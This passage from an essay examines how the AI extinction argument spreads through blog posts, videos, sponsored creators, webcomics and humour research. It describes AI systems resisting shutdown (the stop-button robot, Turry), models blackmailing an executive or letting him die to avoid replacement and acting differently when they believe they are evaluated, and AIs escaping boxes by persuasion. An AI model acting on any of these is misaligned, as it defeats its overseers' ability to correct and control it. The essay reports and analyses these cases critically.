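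He describes the explosion itself well. An AI at the level of a village idiot improves itself until it reaches Einstein's level, and each improvement makes the next one easier and larger. In his example, a machine with the understanding of a four-year-old works out a unified theory of physics within the hour. Ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human, though it is unclear what that would mean.

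Muehlhauser answered that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer. He also noted that only a minority of experts expected a quick jump. In the second part, Urban himself cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, and a 75 percent chance that it would arrive within thirty. So the example most readers will remember is an extreme version of a scenario experts thought unlikely.

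### The staircase

In the second part of his Wait But Why post (2015), Urban draws a staircase of animals, with people a little above chimpanzees. A chimp can become familiar with a skyscraper but can't understand that people built it. A machine two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps, and couldn't explain its work to us even if it tried. During an intelligence explosion, a machine might take years to climb one step, then hours, and eventually climb four steps every second.

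This is mostly an argument for step five. If the gap is that large, people have no more hope of controlling the machine than chimps have of controlling people. Urban compares the plan to unplug it to a spider's plan to starve a human by not giving him a web to catch food with.

In a note, Urban admits that he guessed where to place the animals on the staircase. More importantly, the staircase assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale and that power rises with it. A machine could be far better than us at mathematics and still need people to mine its metals and repair its power lines, at least for a while. The staircase doesn't help readers estimate how long that dependence would last.

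Urban also concludes from the staircase that there is "no way to know" what a superintelligence would do, and that anyone who claims otherwise hasn't understood the idea. He then spends thousands of words on what one would do. These positions are less inconsistent than they seem, because someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without predicting a single move. Urban could similarly say that we can't foresee a superintelligence's methods but can foresee that it would achieve its goal. He would then need to know what that goal was, and he uses the robot to supply one.

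### The handwriting robot

Turry is a robotic arm belonging to Robotica, an imaginary company with 15 employees. It practises writing "We love our customers" by hand. Its makers give it the goal of writing as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, while learning to write more accurately. Turry gets better at improving itself and one day asks for material from which to learn slang. The engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour, because competitors are close behind. A month later, everyone on Earth dies on the same day. Turry covers the planet with stacks of notes and sends out probes to write more elsewhere.

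The story contains all five steps, but Urban uses it mainly to illustrate step four. Turry doesn't come to hate anyone, but people could switch it off or change its goal, which would mean fewer notes, and they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Like the "helpful advice" of Vinge's prisoner, Turry's request for slang sounds harmless and gets the machine out.

Unlike the *Terminator* photographs, the story preserves the point that AI could be dangerous without being evil. Muehlhauser was delighted, and wrote that he was tired of clearing up the confusion about evil robots "even for many AI scientists". *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (Muehlhauser, 2015), a list he compiled that August, includes his answers to the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. He labelled the one to Ng "malevolence confusion", among other things.

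Muehlhauser's corrections to the story are mostly about goals. Urban writes that Turry "turned" unfriendly, but it was unfriendly from the start, in the usual sense of the word, and just too weak to do harm. Urban says much the same later. He also assumes that every AI has a goal, though in 2015 most didn't. Muehlhauser thought Siri, Apple's voice assistant, worked mainly from a long list of rules for answering different requests. But nobody could write a rule for every wind and route a Predator drone might face, so the operator names a destination and the drone works out how to get there. Muehlhauser expected designers to rely more on goals as machines acted more independently.

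Muehlhauser said that perhaps his most important clarification concerned the engineers' plan to get the AI working first and make its goal safe later. He asks readers to imagine a security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert says it can't be done without starting again from a design with security built in. Muehlhauser suspected that most designs for advanced AI would be like Windows in this way. In 2017 he added a note that many people who had thought hard about the problem disagreed.

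Urban's story about Turry is also out of date. He wrote that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be", and his robot destroys the world by following a badly chosen instruction to the letter. Nobody writes a modern chatbot's goals this way. *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, a 2025 beginner's guide by a blogger called Mike, explains that training adjusts billions of numbers until the system predicts text well, then adjusts them further based on people's ratings. Engineers can see the numbers but can't read a goal in them, and there is no line of code where they could type "never harm humans". So the present worry is about aims that nobody chose. Someone who learned about AI from Turry may think the solution is to word the instruction more carefully.

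Mike reuses Urban's staircase but replaces the robot, Turry, with a list of nine stages. In his version, AI overtakes people at everything before it starts building its own successors. This changes the argument, because Mike's AI would already be better than people at strategy and persuasion if self-improvement stalled, while Turry would still be a harmless robot arm. He also includes the race between companies, which Urban used to explain why the engineers broke the rule.

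Urban made the worried experts seem less pessimistic than they were, even though a popular writer has reason to exaggerate. He described them as nervous people who thought that very good and very bad outcomes were both plausible. Muehlhauser replied that many of them were between 65 and 85 percent confident of extinction.

### Who read it

Readers had shared the first part of Urban's article 22,000 times on social media by the day the second part appeared. Ryan, who posted that count on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the article would be the standard popular introduction for the next few years. Muehlhauser thought it was already among the most-read introductions in almost a decade. Guan (2015) recommended it in *Wait But Why*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, as a "perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded the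 first part for a podcast of its core readings.

Other bloggers quoted parts of the article. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quoted the passage about the village idiot and Einstein, and Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quoted the one about the staircase. Both passages are about how clever the machine would become, so anyone who read only those would learn that something godlike might be coming but not why it would harm anyone. Vaughan's worry about garbling therefore applies better to these retellings than to the article.

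Urban's writing on AI may have brought some people into the field. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy surveyed a selected group of people who worked on the long-term future or were interested in doing so. About half as many respondents credited Wait But Why with introducing them to effective altruism or related ideas as credited Giving What We Can, an organisation that exists to promote those ideas. But Urban wrote about many subjects, and some of these readers may have come through other posts. The survey also leaves out people who read the Turry story and did not pursue the subject further.

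A commenter on Ryan's post had thought superintelligence was unlikely but would probably be fatal. After reading Urban, the commenter suspected it was quite likely, and added that even the happy endings sounded like an awful way to organise society. Urban had written at length about those endings, including the end of ageing and tiny robots in the bloodstream, evidently hoping they would balance the frightening ones.

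### A list of names instead of a story

In May 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published "AI Researchers on AI Risk" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was answering people who said that celebrities and philosophers worried about AI but nobody who worked on it did. He listed researchers who had expressed concern, among them Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He also argued that the two sides were closer than they seemed, because both thought a few bright people should start work on the problem and neither wanted to ban AI research. He didn't tell a story or explain an intelligence explosion at any length.

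A list like this is easy to retell accurately. "Some leading AI researchers are worried" fully answered the claim that none were. But it doesn't support any of the five steps, and a reader who knows only this can't explain the danger to a friend. It also doesn't show how common the worry was. Judging by Krueger's memories of the period, a sceptic could have made a longer list. Eight years later, the extinction statement gave Alexander's side a much better list, but it had the same weakness.

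After his lists, Alexander and four others wrote AI 2027, a story about an intelligence explosion published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, led the project. In the story, a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research, each system helps to build the next, and one of them acquires aims its makers didn't intend. In one ending the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control.

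AI 2027 explains steps one to three better than Urban does, because the improvement happens inside a company with budgets, rivals and nervous employees, and takes months instead of ninety minutes. But it gives dates, which many readers will take as a prediction despite its qualifications. If the dates pass uneventfully, those readers may discard the argument too. Mike read AI 2027 in May 2025 and decided within six months to change careers. By then he had also read books and research papers and taken a course, so AI 2027 seems to have started a process that the other material completed.

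### From blogs to video

Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about a decade, wrote in a comment on Muehlhauser's page that Urban "got much closer" than nearly anyone else writing for that audience. Miles himself explains the subject in smaller pieces. In a 2017 video for the channel Computerphile, he imagines a robot whose goal is to make tea and whose owner has fitted it with a stop button. When a baby is in the robot's way, the owner reaches for the button, and the robot fights her off because it can't make tea if it is stopped. She could make it value being stopped just as much as making tea, but then it would press the button itself at once, since that is easier. Viewers learn one problem from step four that they can explain to somebody else, but they don't learn how such a robot could overpower humanity.

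Rational Animations, a YouTube channel of animated films, explains step five more cleverly by adapting a story by Yudkowsky in which the people of Earth discover that slow-thinking aliens are running their world as a simulation. Humanity has generations to work out how to get free while the aliens barely notice that anything has happened. The situation is the same as in Vinge's example of the house with the jailers. It works better than the staircase because viewers spend ten minutes hoping the clever captives will escape, so they don't need persuading that a clever machine might escape too.

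In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours made AI 2027 into a video that millions of people watched. Explaining a scenario in half an hour means dropping most of its footnotes and, with them, many of its qualifications. But the argument is mostly the order of events, so the video can keep all five steps. A film of a list like Alexander's could keep all the content too, but it would bore viewers.

The biggest production so far is *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary in which the director Daniel Roher questions pessimists, optimists and the heads of AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports 5.8 million YouTube views for its trailer. Besides the false balance that Weiss-Blatt complained of, the film has the problem that each interviewee gives only a conclusion and a reason or two, so the audience has to judge by who seems trustworthy. The trailer has even less room for reasons, so its viewers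 saw something closer to the cover of *Time* than to Urban's article.

### Paying for an audience

Building an audience from nothing is slow. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026, despite titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

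The comparison makes sponsorship look a bit better than it is, because people who watch an AI safety group's channel have chosen the subject, while many *SciShow* viewers would have watched an episode on any other topic. But ControlAI pays Green in order to reach people who weren't looking for the subject.

The Future of Life Institute also funds digital media. It started a programme for this in 2025 and has funded 30 projects. It says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, a year's spending would average $40,000 per project across 30 projects.

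The Frame Fellowship supports creators who already have an audience. About a dozen of them took part in an eight-week programme, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about novels. The programme ended with the event in Berkeley where Jeffrey Ladish spoke. While it ran, 60 percent of what they made had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean the risk of catastrophe or automation at work. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers jobs. She said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". About 70 percent of her audience are women.

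The money therefore funds a mixture of content, including some about the present harms that the third camp wants to start from. Anyone who counts all these views as warnings about extinction will overestimate how many people have heard one.

In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare AI safety channels by the minutes of viewing that each produced per dollar. They then weighted the minutes by who was watching, how faithfully the video explained its subject and how useful they thought the message was. Minutes are certainly better than views, because YouTube counts a view long before anyone has learned anything. A made-up case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a sponsor pays $40,000 for a video with 1.6 million views. If the average viewer watches six minutes about AI, the sponsor gets

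$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000 \times 6}{40{,}000} = 240 \text{ minutes per dollar.}$$

If the sponsor gets a one-minute message inside a video about something else, the same money buys 40.

Neither figure accounts for what viewers did afterwards or what they would have watched otherwise. Someone watching her fifth video about AI risk this month adds as many minutes as someone new to the subject. The quality weights are only as good as the judgement of the people who choose them, and people who fund outreach are likely to rate a message highly when they agree with it. Averages also hide rare, large effects. If one viewer in a million changes career, as Mike did, he may be worth more to the sponsor than all the others together, but the estimate would count only the few minutes he watched.

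### "Blackmail" and "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI risk with more than 300,000 subscribers. He told the creators in Berkeley about a video that had flopped, on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz found another result deep in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". The video then got 10 million views.

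As Mike summarises the experiment, the researchers gave AI models a goal and access to a company's emails. The models learned that a fictional executive called Kyle was about to shut them down and was cheating on his wife. Most of the models blackmailed him. In another version, the executive wanted to replace the model, which chose actions that led to his death.

Spartz didn't make the murder up, but the word "murder" leaves out that there was no victim and that the researchers had arranged the situation to see whether a model would go that far. "Blackmail" leaves out the same things, so "murder" isn't obviously less accurate. It does suggest malice, though, and a viewer who imagines a machine with a grudge misses what Turry was meant to teach. The experiment is evidence for step four, since the models put their goal ahead of a man's life, but it has nothing to do with machines that design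 better machines.

The fact that the result came from a test isn't enough reason to dismiss it. In the same research, according to Mike, a model blackmailed in 6 percent of cases when it thought it was being evaluated and in 55 percent when it thought the situation was real. The artificial setting may have made the model look better than it would elsewhere, but the cases in which it believed the story may also have differed in other ways.

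A harder question is how the title affects people who never watch the video. If one in 20 showings of the title leads to a view, ten million views would require 200 million showings, and in 190 million of those someone would have seen the word "murder" and scrolled on. Any care Spartz took in the video made no difference to them. He could reply that with the original title, hardly anyone saw the careful version either.

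I'd be inclined to let him have this one title, if he were the only person choosing titles.

But he told the story to a room of creators as advice, and they learned that the most lethal detail in a paper attracts the audience. Some papers have no such detail, and creators who need one will be tempted to exaggerate.

Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over, because stories appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion". This may be the more honest choice, since readers know that Turry is fictional, whereas a title about a laboratory test looks like news.

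### Sponsors and doubters

YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, and American consumer law requires them to disclose who is paying when the payment might affect how people take the message. A viewer who notices the label learns that the creator was paid, but not necessarily that ControlAI wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The fellowship is less clear. A creator who has to spend 60 percent of her output on AI for eight weeks can still say whatever she likes about it, but her followers might reasonably want to know why she has suddenly taken up the subject. Weiss-Blatt's demand that newspapers disclose funding applies equally to video makers.

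Green is an unusual choice of messenger because he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He also wrote "I dunno", and adds that he is a very optimistic person and that the technology is very weird. He said in a statement that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and he has interviewed Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in unsponsored videos on his own channel.

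It is fine to explain an argument one doubts, as teachers often do. But people watch Green partly because they trust his judgement, and some will assume that he wouldn't present a danger he didn't believe in. Those viewers would credit ControlAI with an endorsement that Green never made. A presenter in his position could state his doubts in the sponsored video, although few sponsors would want to pay for that.

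## Do comics and jokes spread the idea or make it laughable?

Webcomics joked about superintelligence years before anyone paid a YouTube creator to explain it. A typical strip has a few drawings and a few dozen words, and people share it because it is funny, whether or not they believe it. If Vaughan was right that ideas with many parts get garbled, comics should garble this one badly. They might also make the idea look like something only a fool would take seriously.

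Many of the strips are about the *singularity*, a term Vinge popularized for the point when machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. Some people use it to mean an intelligence explosion, and others use it for a looser set of hopes, such as copying one's mind into a computer.

### A loop of wrenches and a dinosaur

"A Short History of Tool Use," from Zach Weinersmith's daily webcomic *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC), has four drawings. A person uses a wrench on a rock, then a chain of wrenches on a tower, then a chain of wrenches on their own head. In the last drawing, the chain bends into a loop.

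This is close to Good's argument about machines that design machines. People make tools, use the tools to improve themselves, and finally have tools that improve tools. The strip conveys the first two steps of the five-step argument with almost no words. It conveys less of the third, because a loop shows that improvement feeds back into itself but not how strongly. Yudkowsky's fizzle, combustion and explosion would all look the same in the drawing. The strip also leaves out goals, so if the person is missing from the last drawing, readers can't tell whether the wrenches killed him or he left because nobody needed him any more.

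One reader on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, doubted that anyone who hadn't already heard of self-improving AI would know what the strip was about. If the reader was right, the strip could amuse people who already knew the idea but could do little to spread it.

In an SMBC strip from January 2011, an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, then destroys them because they had expected it to be hostile. The strip keeps the self-improvement and human defeat of the usual argument but changes the AI's motive. In the usual argument, the AI needs no provocation, because people are in its way whatever they think of it. Someone who took the strip literally would conclude that the safest policy is to stop warning people about AI.

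A LessWrong commenter defended roughly that conclusion. He wrote that people are hostile to dogs they expect to be hostile, and that an AI which values its own survival above human life might likewise strike first against people who fear it. Another replied that anyone who builds an AI with those priorities has more or less lost already, because it would probably wipe people out once it was strong enough, frightened or not. A third thought there would be at most a brief period when people and the AI could destroy each other, and that a fast-improving AI would pass through it before anyone noticed.

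Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* discusses a serious counterpart to the joke. This is "self-fulfilling misalignment", the worry that chatbots trained on stories and research papers about scheming machines will imitate those machines. If a prompt resembles such a story, the model may scheme because that is how the text usually continues. The mechanism differs from the one in the strip because it doesn't involve fear or resentment, but in both cases people's expectations help to bring about the behaviour.

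Smithsonian magazine's *Interview With Ryan North, Creator of Dinosaur Comics* explains that the comic's art never changes. In every strip, a T. rex talks with two other dinosaurs while nearly stepping on a small house, a car and a woman. The strip on the singularity therefore couldn't show a machine and had to convey the whole idea through dialogue. LessWrong readers thought it matched the views of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, because it described an intelligence explosion and not just rapid progress in general. But one of them noticed that it never mentioned *Friendly AI*, their term for AI whose goals are safe for people, which set the institute apart from other enthusiasts.

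So North kept the explosion and dropped the fourth step. (His stock drawing would have illustrated that step rather well, since the T. rex has nothing against the woman under his foot.)

### Three strips from xkcd

Randall Munroe published "AI-Box Experiment" in November 2014 as a strip of xkcd, his webcomic about science and computing. The title refers to the proposal to keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer, the "box", and only talk to it. The page *1450* on explain xkcd, a fan wiki about the comic, describes how Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in conversations with people who had bet money that nothing could persuade them to release it. Some of them released him. He has refused to publish the transcripts, saying that readers might decide his arguments wouldn't have worked on them.

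In the strip, a man explains to another in a black hat that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into letting it out. The man in the hat opens the box without any persuasion. A small glowing star floats out and says, "hey. i liked that box. put me back." The man refuses. The star fills the panel with blinding light and repeats the demand in capitals, and he hurriedly puts it back.

The AI has finished improving itself before the strip begins. Step five takes one panel, in which the AI easily gets its way. The strip treats step four unusually, because its AI has a goal that people don't share but no malice. Readers laugh because the goal seems harmless.

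In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread about the strip, one commenter pointed out that an AI determined to stay in its box might still want to take over the universe. Another predicted that in about an hour it would come out for ten minutes and set off events that would destroy all life on Earth, so that nobody could open the box again. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine that manipulates the outside world to stay inside would be badly designed. According to explain xkcd, some researchers have proposed AIs that would want to stay in the box and answer questions, because that goal may be easier to specify than doing good in the world. The strip is therefore one inference away from the argument for step four, but the people who made that inference already knew the argument.

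Munroe's "Singularity" (2016) is less about AI than about the people who look forward to it. A voice announces that the singularity has arrived, and a man's laptop rises from his desk. When he asks whether he can print his file first, it answers "Nope!" and flies away. He finds his phone in another room. It confesses that it "was not a true believer" and says that the two of them must now face the tribulation, and he goes to look for a book.

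explain xkcd's *1668* identifies the joke as a version of the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful into heaven and leave everyone else to a time of suffering. The comparison was already familiar. World of Weird Things' *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011) had described superhuman AI as something that believers in the singularity revere as "a kind of Rapture". Munroe's laptops are rude, but they do nothing to people except leave. The strip gives no reason to think that machines will improve themselves or that they won't, so anyone it puts off the idea has reacted to the believers.

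"Superintelligent AIs" followed in June 2022, soon after Blake Lemoine's claims about Google's chatbot. Three AIs, drawn as white lumps, hover over two people and lecture them. The first explains what Turing really meant by his test for machine intelligence, the second starts a story about an AI in a box, and the third poses a version of the trolley problem with three tracks. The caption says that nobody should have been surprised, since AI researchers made the AIs.

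These AIs have picked up interests from their makers that nobody meant to give them. In one respect this is closer to modern worries than Tim Urban's handwriting robot, because no engineer typed in a goal. But the interests are human ones, and the worst they could cause is boredom. According to explain xkcd's *2635*, someone later asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to finish the AIs' interrupted sentences, and it wrote that the AI in the box told the human that "there was no AI in the box".

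| Strip | Self-improvement | What the AI wants |
|---|---|---|
| "A Short History of Tool Use" | A loop of wrenches | Nothing is shown |
| SMBC, January 2011 | Shown | To destroy people, because they expected hostility |
| *Dinosaur Comics* | Explained in dialogue | Safe goals are not discussed |
| "AI-Box Experiment" | Over before the strip begins | To stay in its box |
| "Singularity" | Announced, not shown | To leave |
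| "Superintelligent AIs" | None, since researchers built them | To talk about thought experiments |

### Why indifference is hard to draw

A cartoonist can draw an AI improving itself because that is an event, but indifference is hard to draw because a character in a comic scene has to feel something. Anger is the easiest feeling to choose, because readers recognise it at once and it explains why the machine attacks.

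Stories understate the power of superintelligence for a similar reason. A comedy writer pointed out that Cortana, the AI assistant in the video game *Halo*, can break into a city's computers from a distance and take over its weapons, so she doesn't really need the armoured soldier the player controls. The writer added that a game in which the soldier ate tacos in the cafeteria while she won the war would be more logical, but probably wouldn't have sold as well.

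Comics can show indifference, though. In *Alien AI*, a rat asks a visiting alien whether its advanced civilisation has a great AI. The alien says that it used to have one, which created its own AI, which created another, and that these "converted our planet to semiconductors". Its people have wandered the galaxy ever since. These few lines of dialogue contain nearly the whole argument, in which AIs improve on themselves, want something that has nothing to do with the aliens, and win. The comic works because a victim tells the story afterwards, so the artist doesn't have to give the AI a face.

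Many robot jokes instead make the machines incompetent. In 2012 Munroe wrote a comic essay about a robot uprising in which the robots soon break down or get stuck against walls. Gizmodo's *This is how a real robot uprising would play out* quotes his assumption that all our present machines turn on us, with no technological advances. This assumption removes the first three steps of the argument, so the essay addresses only what the robots of 2012 could do, which is a fair question. The headline of Smithsonian magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* presents the same essay as general reassurance, which its assumption doesn't support.

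The robots in *ml apocalypse* lose a war because they fight with spears and rocks. They had studied historical data, in which most winners used pre-modern weapons. This is a good joke about machine learning, since real systems also pick up misleading patterns from their data. But it also suggests such mistakes make AI harmless, although a system can learn the wrong goal and still be very good at reaching it.

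Munroe thinks AI is worth worrying about. In "Robots", a man announces that "we're definitely all gonna die" after watching a video of a walking machine. "Robot Future" appeared in March 2018, two days after Stephen Hawking's death, and the explain xkcd page *1968* contrasts it with Hawking's warnings. Munroe worries about trouble that comes before any AI becomes self-aware. That puts him closer to the critics who want more attention for nearer dangers than to people who find the whole subject silly.

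### How LessWrong took the jokes

People who believed the argument followed these comics closely. In *Comic about the Singularity*, a LessWrong thread from around January 2010, the poster links to an early SMBC strip and remarks that the cartoonist clearly "hasn't read the proper Eliezer essay(s)", meaning Yudkowsky's. The poster also read SMBC regularly and found it very funny. Another member welcomed the strip as a change from the forum's heavier posts, and a third member thought it was insightful, though partly by accident.

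That October a member proposed a central list of references to the singularity in popular culture, as part of public relations. Contributors added television episodes, video games, Reddit threads and many SMBC strips. One contributor reviewed about thirty strips and noted which ones repeated "standard free-will confusion". Another member had started a "theoretically humorous" webcomic about the singularity. One reader was amused several times, while another gave up halfway through the first strip.

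A list like this records what cartoonists joke about, so it can't show what readers believed afterward. A member called the *Dinosaur Comics* strip a sign that the intelligence explosion was gaining "cultural traction", but the strip showed only that one cartoonist had heard of the idea and expected his readers to understand it.

The strip in which fear makes the AI hostile was more contentious. *Image*, a thread from January 2011, presented it as "another uninformed perspective on risks from AI". The original poster argued that the public already knows AI might be dangerous but doesn't see why danger would be the norm, so campaigners should explain the risks instead of announcing that they exist. Others took the strip as a parody of science fiction. One said that Weinersmith was very clever and would easily understand the real issues, and another that writers simplify for plot or a laugh,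 not because they are stupid. These replies seem right, since an unrealistic cartoon doesn't show that the cartoonist is uninformed.

The thread then turned into a serious argument about step four. One side held that most possible minds would not care about people. A commenter called SarahC answered that engineers don't pick minds at random and would probably model an AI partly on human thinking, so it might share some human values. SarahC compared this to the way people instinctively give machines something like faces. Another commenter replied that almost anyone can doodle a recognisable face but hardly anyone can write down human values. A third said that people build the wish not to get hurt into ordinary objects, such as car airbags and mended floorboards. Someone replied that airbags capture one value at a time, usually one thought of in advance.

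Two members also disagreed about testing. Programmers normally get software to work by testing it and fixing what goes wrong, so one member expected engineers to practise on AI inside a secure system and restore it to factory settings between tests. The other doubted that a system could be sealed well enough to be safe and still let engineers see whether the AI was friendly. The joke leaves out step four, and it led these readers to discuss that step at length, but they were not typical readers.

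One participant said that a "highly intelligent" friend, an outsider, had shared the strip on Facebook as "Reason #217 why the singularity isn't that big of a thing", and asked for a short way to correct him. Somebody suggested "Webcomics aren't real". The friend may have been joking too, but people who fear ridicule would expect this kind of reaction.

Believers could enjoy the jokes too. *Change of Plans* (Socrates, 2011), a post on a blog about the singularity, reproduced a cartoon about killing all humans that had been circulating among enthusiasts. Socrates had read the cartoon a dozen times and laughed every time.

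LessWrong users found Munroe's AI-box strip harder to laugh at because of its hover text, in which he claims to be building an AI that will forever torment anyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people". Roko's basilisk is the suggestion, by the LessWrong user Roko, that a future superintelligence might torture people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped to create it. Some readers were horrified, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made the idea far better known.

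A regular xkcd reader on the forum complained that the strip would introduce many people to the AI-box idea alongside an unimportant and very speculative one, which it presented as something to mock. Other members wanted to direct curious visitors to readable articles on AI boxes or to MIRI's mathematics. Yudkowsky replied on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong that the strip hadn't mentioned. Moderators removed the comment and later restored an edited version.

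Several members thought Yudkowsky's tone did more damage than the joke. One drafted a cheerful apology for him, admitting that he had overreacted and that everybody has bad moments on the internet. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, and someone replied, "Blasphemy, our mascot is a paperclip." One member was grateful for the affair because it had helped him stop idolising Yudkowsky and start disagreeing with him.

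The ridicule in this case was about a forum and its most famous member and did not address the five steps, but newcomers who judge an idea by the people who hold it may not have noticed the difference. An angry reply about an old embarrassment also gave them something else to laugh at.

### Paperclips, a monster and television

The forum's mascot comes from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a *paperclip maximiser*, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Like Urban's handwriting robot, it illustrates that a machine can be deadly without malice, and it can mislead people in the same way about where the goal comes from.

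In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the idea into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game made almost entirely of text and numbers. The player is the AI, and at first makes one paperclip with each click of a button. The player sells the paperclips, buys machines that make more, and earns people's trust, partly through gifts such as a cure for cancer. The player uses that trust to get more processors and memory. Eventually the player releases hypnotic drones, the customers disappear from the screen, and the whole Earth becomes raw material. Space probes then turn the rest of the universe into raw material too.

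The game ends at 30 septendecillion paperclips, or $3 \times 10^{55}$. Someone who started with one paperclip and kept doubling would pass that number at the 185th doubling, since

$$2^{184} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{55} \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{185} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{55}.$$

Players watch this growth and want it to go faster. Lantz also gets around the problem of depicting indifference by giving the goal to the player, who is too busy making paperclips to think about the customers. The game contains nearly the whole argument, except that the AI upgrades itself instead of designing successors.

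The best-known picture of a chatbot among AI researchers is probably the *shoggoth*, a drawing that spread on Twitter after the release of ChatGPT. It shows a mass of tentacles and eyes, borrowed from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, holding up a small smiling mask. The monster stands for a language model after its first round of training, and the mask for the later round that makes it polite. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, the drawing leaves the machine's aims unknown. But someone new to the subject sees a monster, and monsters in stories are usually hungry or cruel. Lovecraft's shoggoths rebelled against the makers who had bred them as servants.

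Television comedy has used many versions of the idea. In a 2010 episode of *The Big Bang Theory*, the physicist Sheldon tries to live long enough to reach the singularity, which he expects around 2060, so that he can move his mind into a machine. The episode leaves out the danger. HBO's *Silicon Valley* conveyed it much better in its last season, in 2019. In one scene, an engineer tells his AI to get rid of the bugs in some software, and it deletes the software. Viewers learn in a few seconds that a machine can follow an instruction without doing what the speaker wanted. In the final episode, the main characters discover that their own AI has learned to break encryption, and they sabotage its launch to protect everyone else.

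John Scalzi's 2010 short story "When the Yogurt Took Over", which became an episode of Netflix's *Love, Death & Robots*, shows step five without any fighting. Scientists accidentally create an intelligent yogurt, which offers the government a plan to pay off the national debt. The politicians don't follow it exactly, the economy collapses, and people hand the yogurt supreme power because it is better at running things. Bill Joy had worried about much the same process in 2000.

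Other comedians focus on the harms AI already causes. In a 2023 episode of *Last Week Tonight* about AI, John Oliver spent much of the time on biased hiring software and on systems whose decisions nobody can explain. He worried more about AI being stupid in ways people can't predict than about it being too clever.

Robot jokes continued after the incidents of 2026. On 4 August, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Weinersmith (2026) published the strip *Wants*. In its hidden text, he assured a "robot overlord" that he had no fetish for robot overlords.

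### What experiments on humour found

According to one theory in psychology, listeners tend to argue back less when they are laughing, and they like the speaker more. But they may also dismiss what they heard as just a joke and keep their opinions.

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested whether humor makes a message more persuasive in *All Joking Aside* (2007), where students read funny or more serious messages about social issues. Students paid close attention to the funny messages, raised fewer objections to them and liked their source better. But they also discounted these messages more, which tended to cancel out the benefits. The researchers found some evidence of a *sleeper effect*, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember what it said but forget their reason for discounting it.

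The messages in that experiment weren't about AI. If comics about AI work in the same way, a sleeper effect would help campaigners spread their idea, but it would also spread any distortions in the joke. Suppose the friend with 217 reasons forgets in a year that he dismissed the SMBC strip as a joke. He would be left with the idea that AI turns on people who are afraid of it.

Satire about climate change has had more immediate effects. In 2014 John Oliver staged what he called a statistically representative debate, in which three people who doubted climate change faced 97 scientists, all talking at once. In an experiment by Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight, students who watched the segment became more likely to believe in global warming and to think that most scientists do. The effect on beliefs about scientists' views was strongest among the students least interested in science, whom a lecture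 would probably not have reached.

Unlike with most AI comics, nobody could remember that joke and forget its point, because the crowded stage itself showed how widely climate scientists agree about warming. A similar sketch about AI would be hard to write honestly, because researchers disagree far more about extinction than climate scientists do about warming.

In a 2018 experiment, Christofer Skurka and colleagues showed young adults short videos of a weather forecaster talking about climate change in a funny, frightening or neutral way. Both the funny and the frightening versions made viewers more willing to take part in climate activism, but the frightening one also made the danger seem greater. Jokes might therefore help campaigners get people to act without helping people grasp how bad things could get. However, the experiment measured intentions, and most people intend to do more than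 they do. Viewers also already knew what climate change was, whereas many people who come across superintelligence in a comic have no serious version to compare it with.

One experiment concerns AI, though not extinction. In *Wit meets wisdom* (2025), Alexandra Frank and colleagues showed people social media posts in which a scientist joked about AI. Some jokes used satire, some gave AI human qualities, and some did both. Jokes that did both got the most laughs, and people who laughed more also liked the scientist more and found this way of communicating more legitimate.

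The experiment measured how people see scientists, so it doesn't show whether such jokes make anyone more or less worried about AI. It does give cartoonists a reason to keep drawing machines with human feelings, which is usually how an indifferent AI comes to be portrayed as angry.

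## How far apart are experts and the public?

In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a large survey of AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Together, these figures give the impression that the public is frightened and the experts are not.

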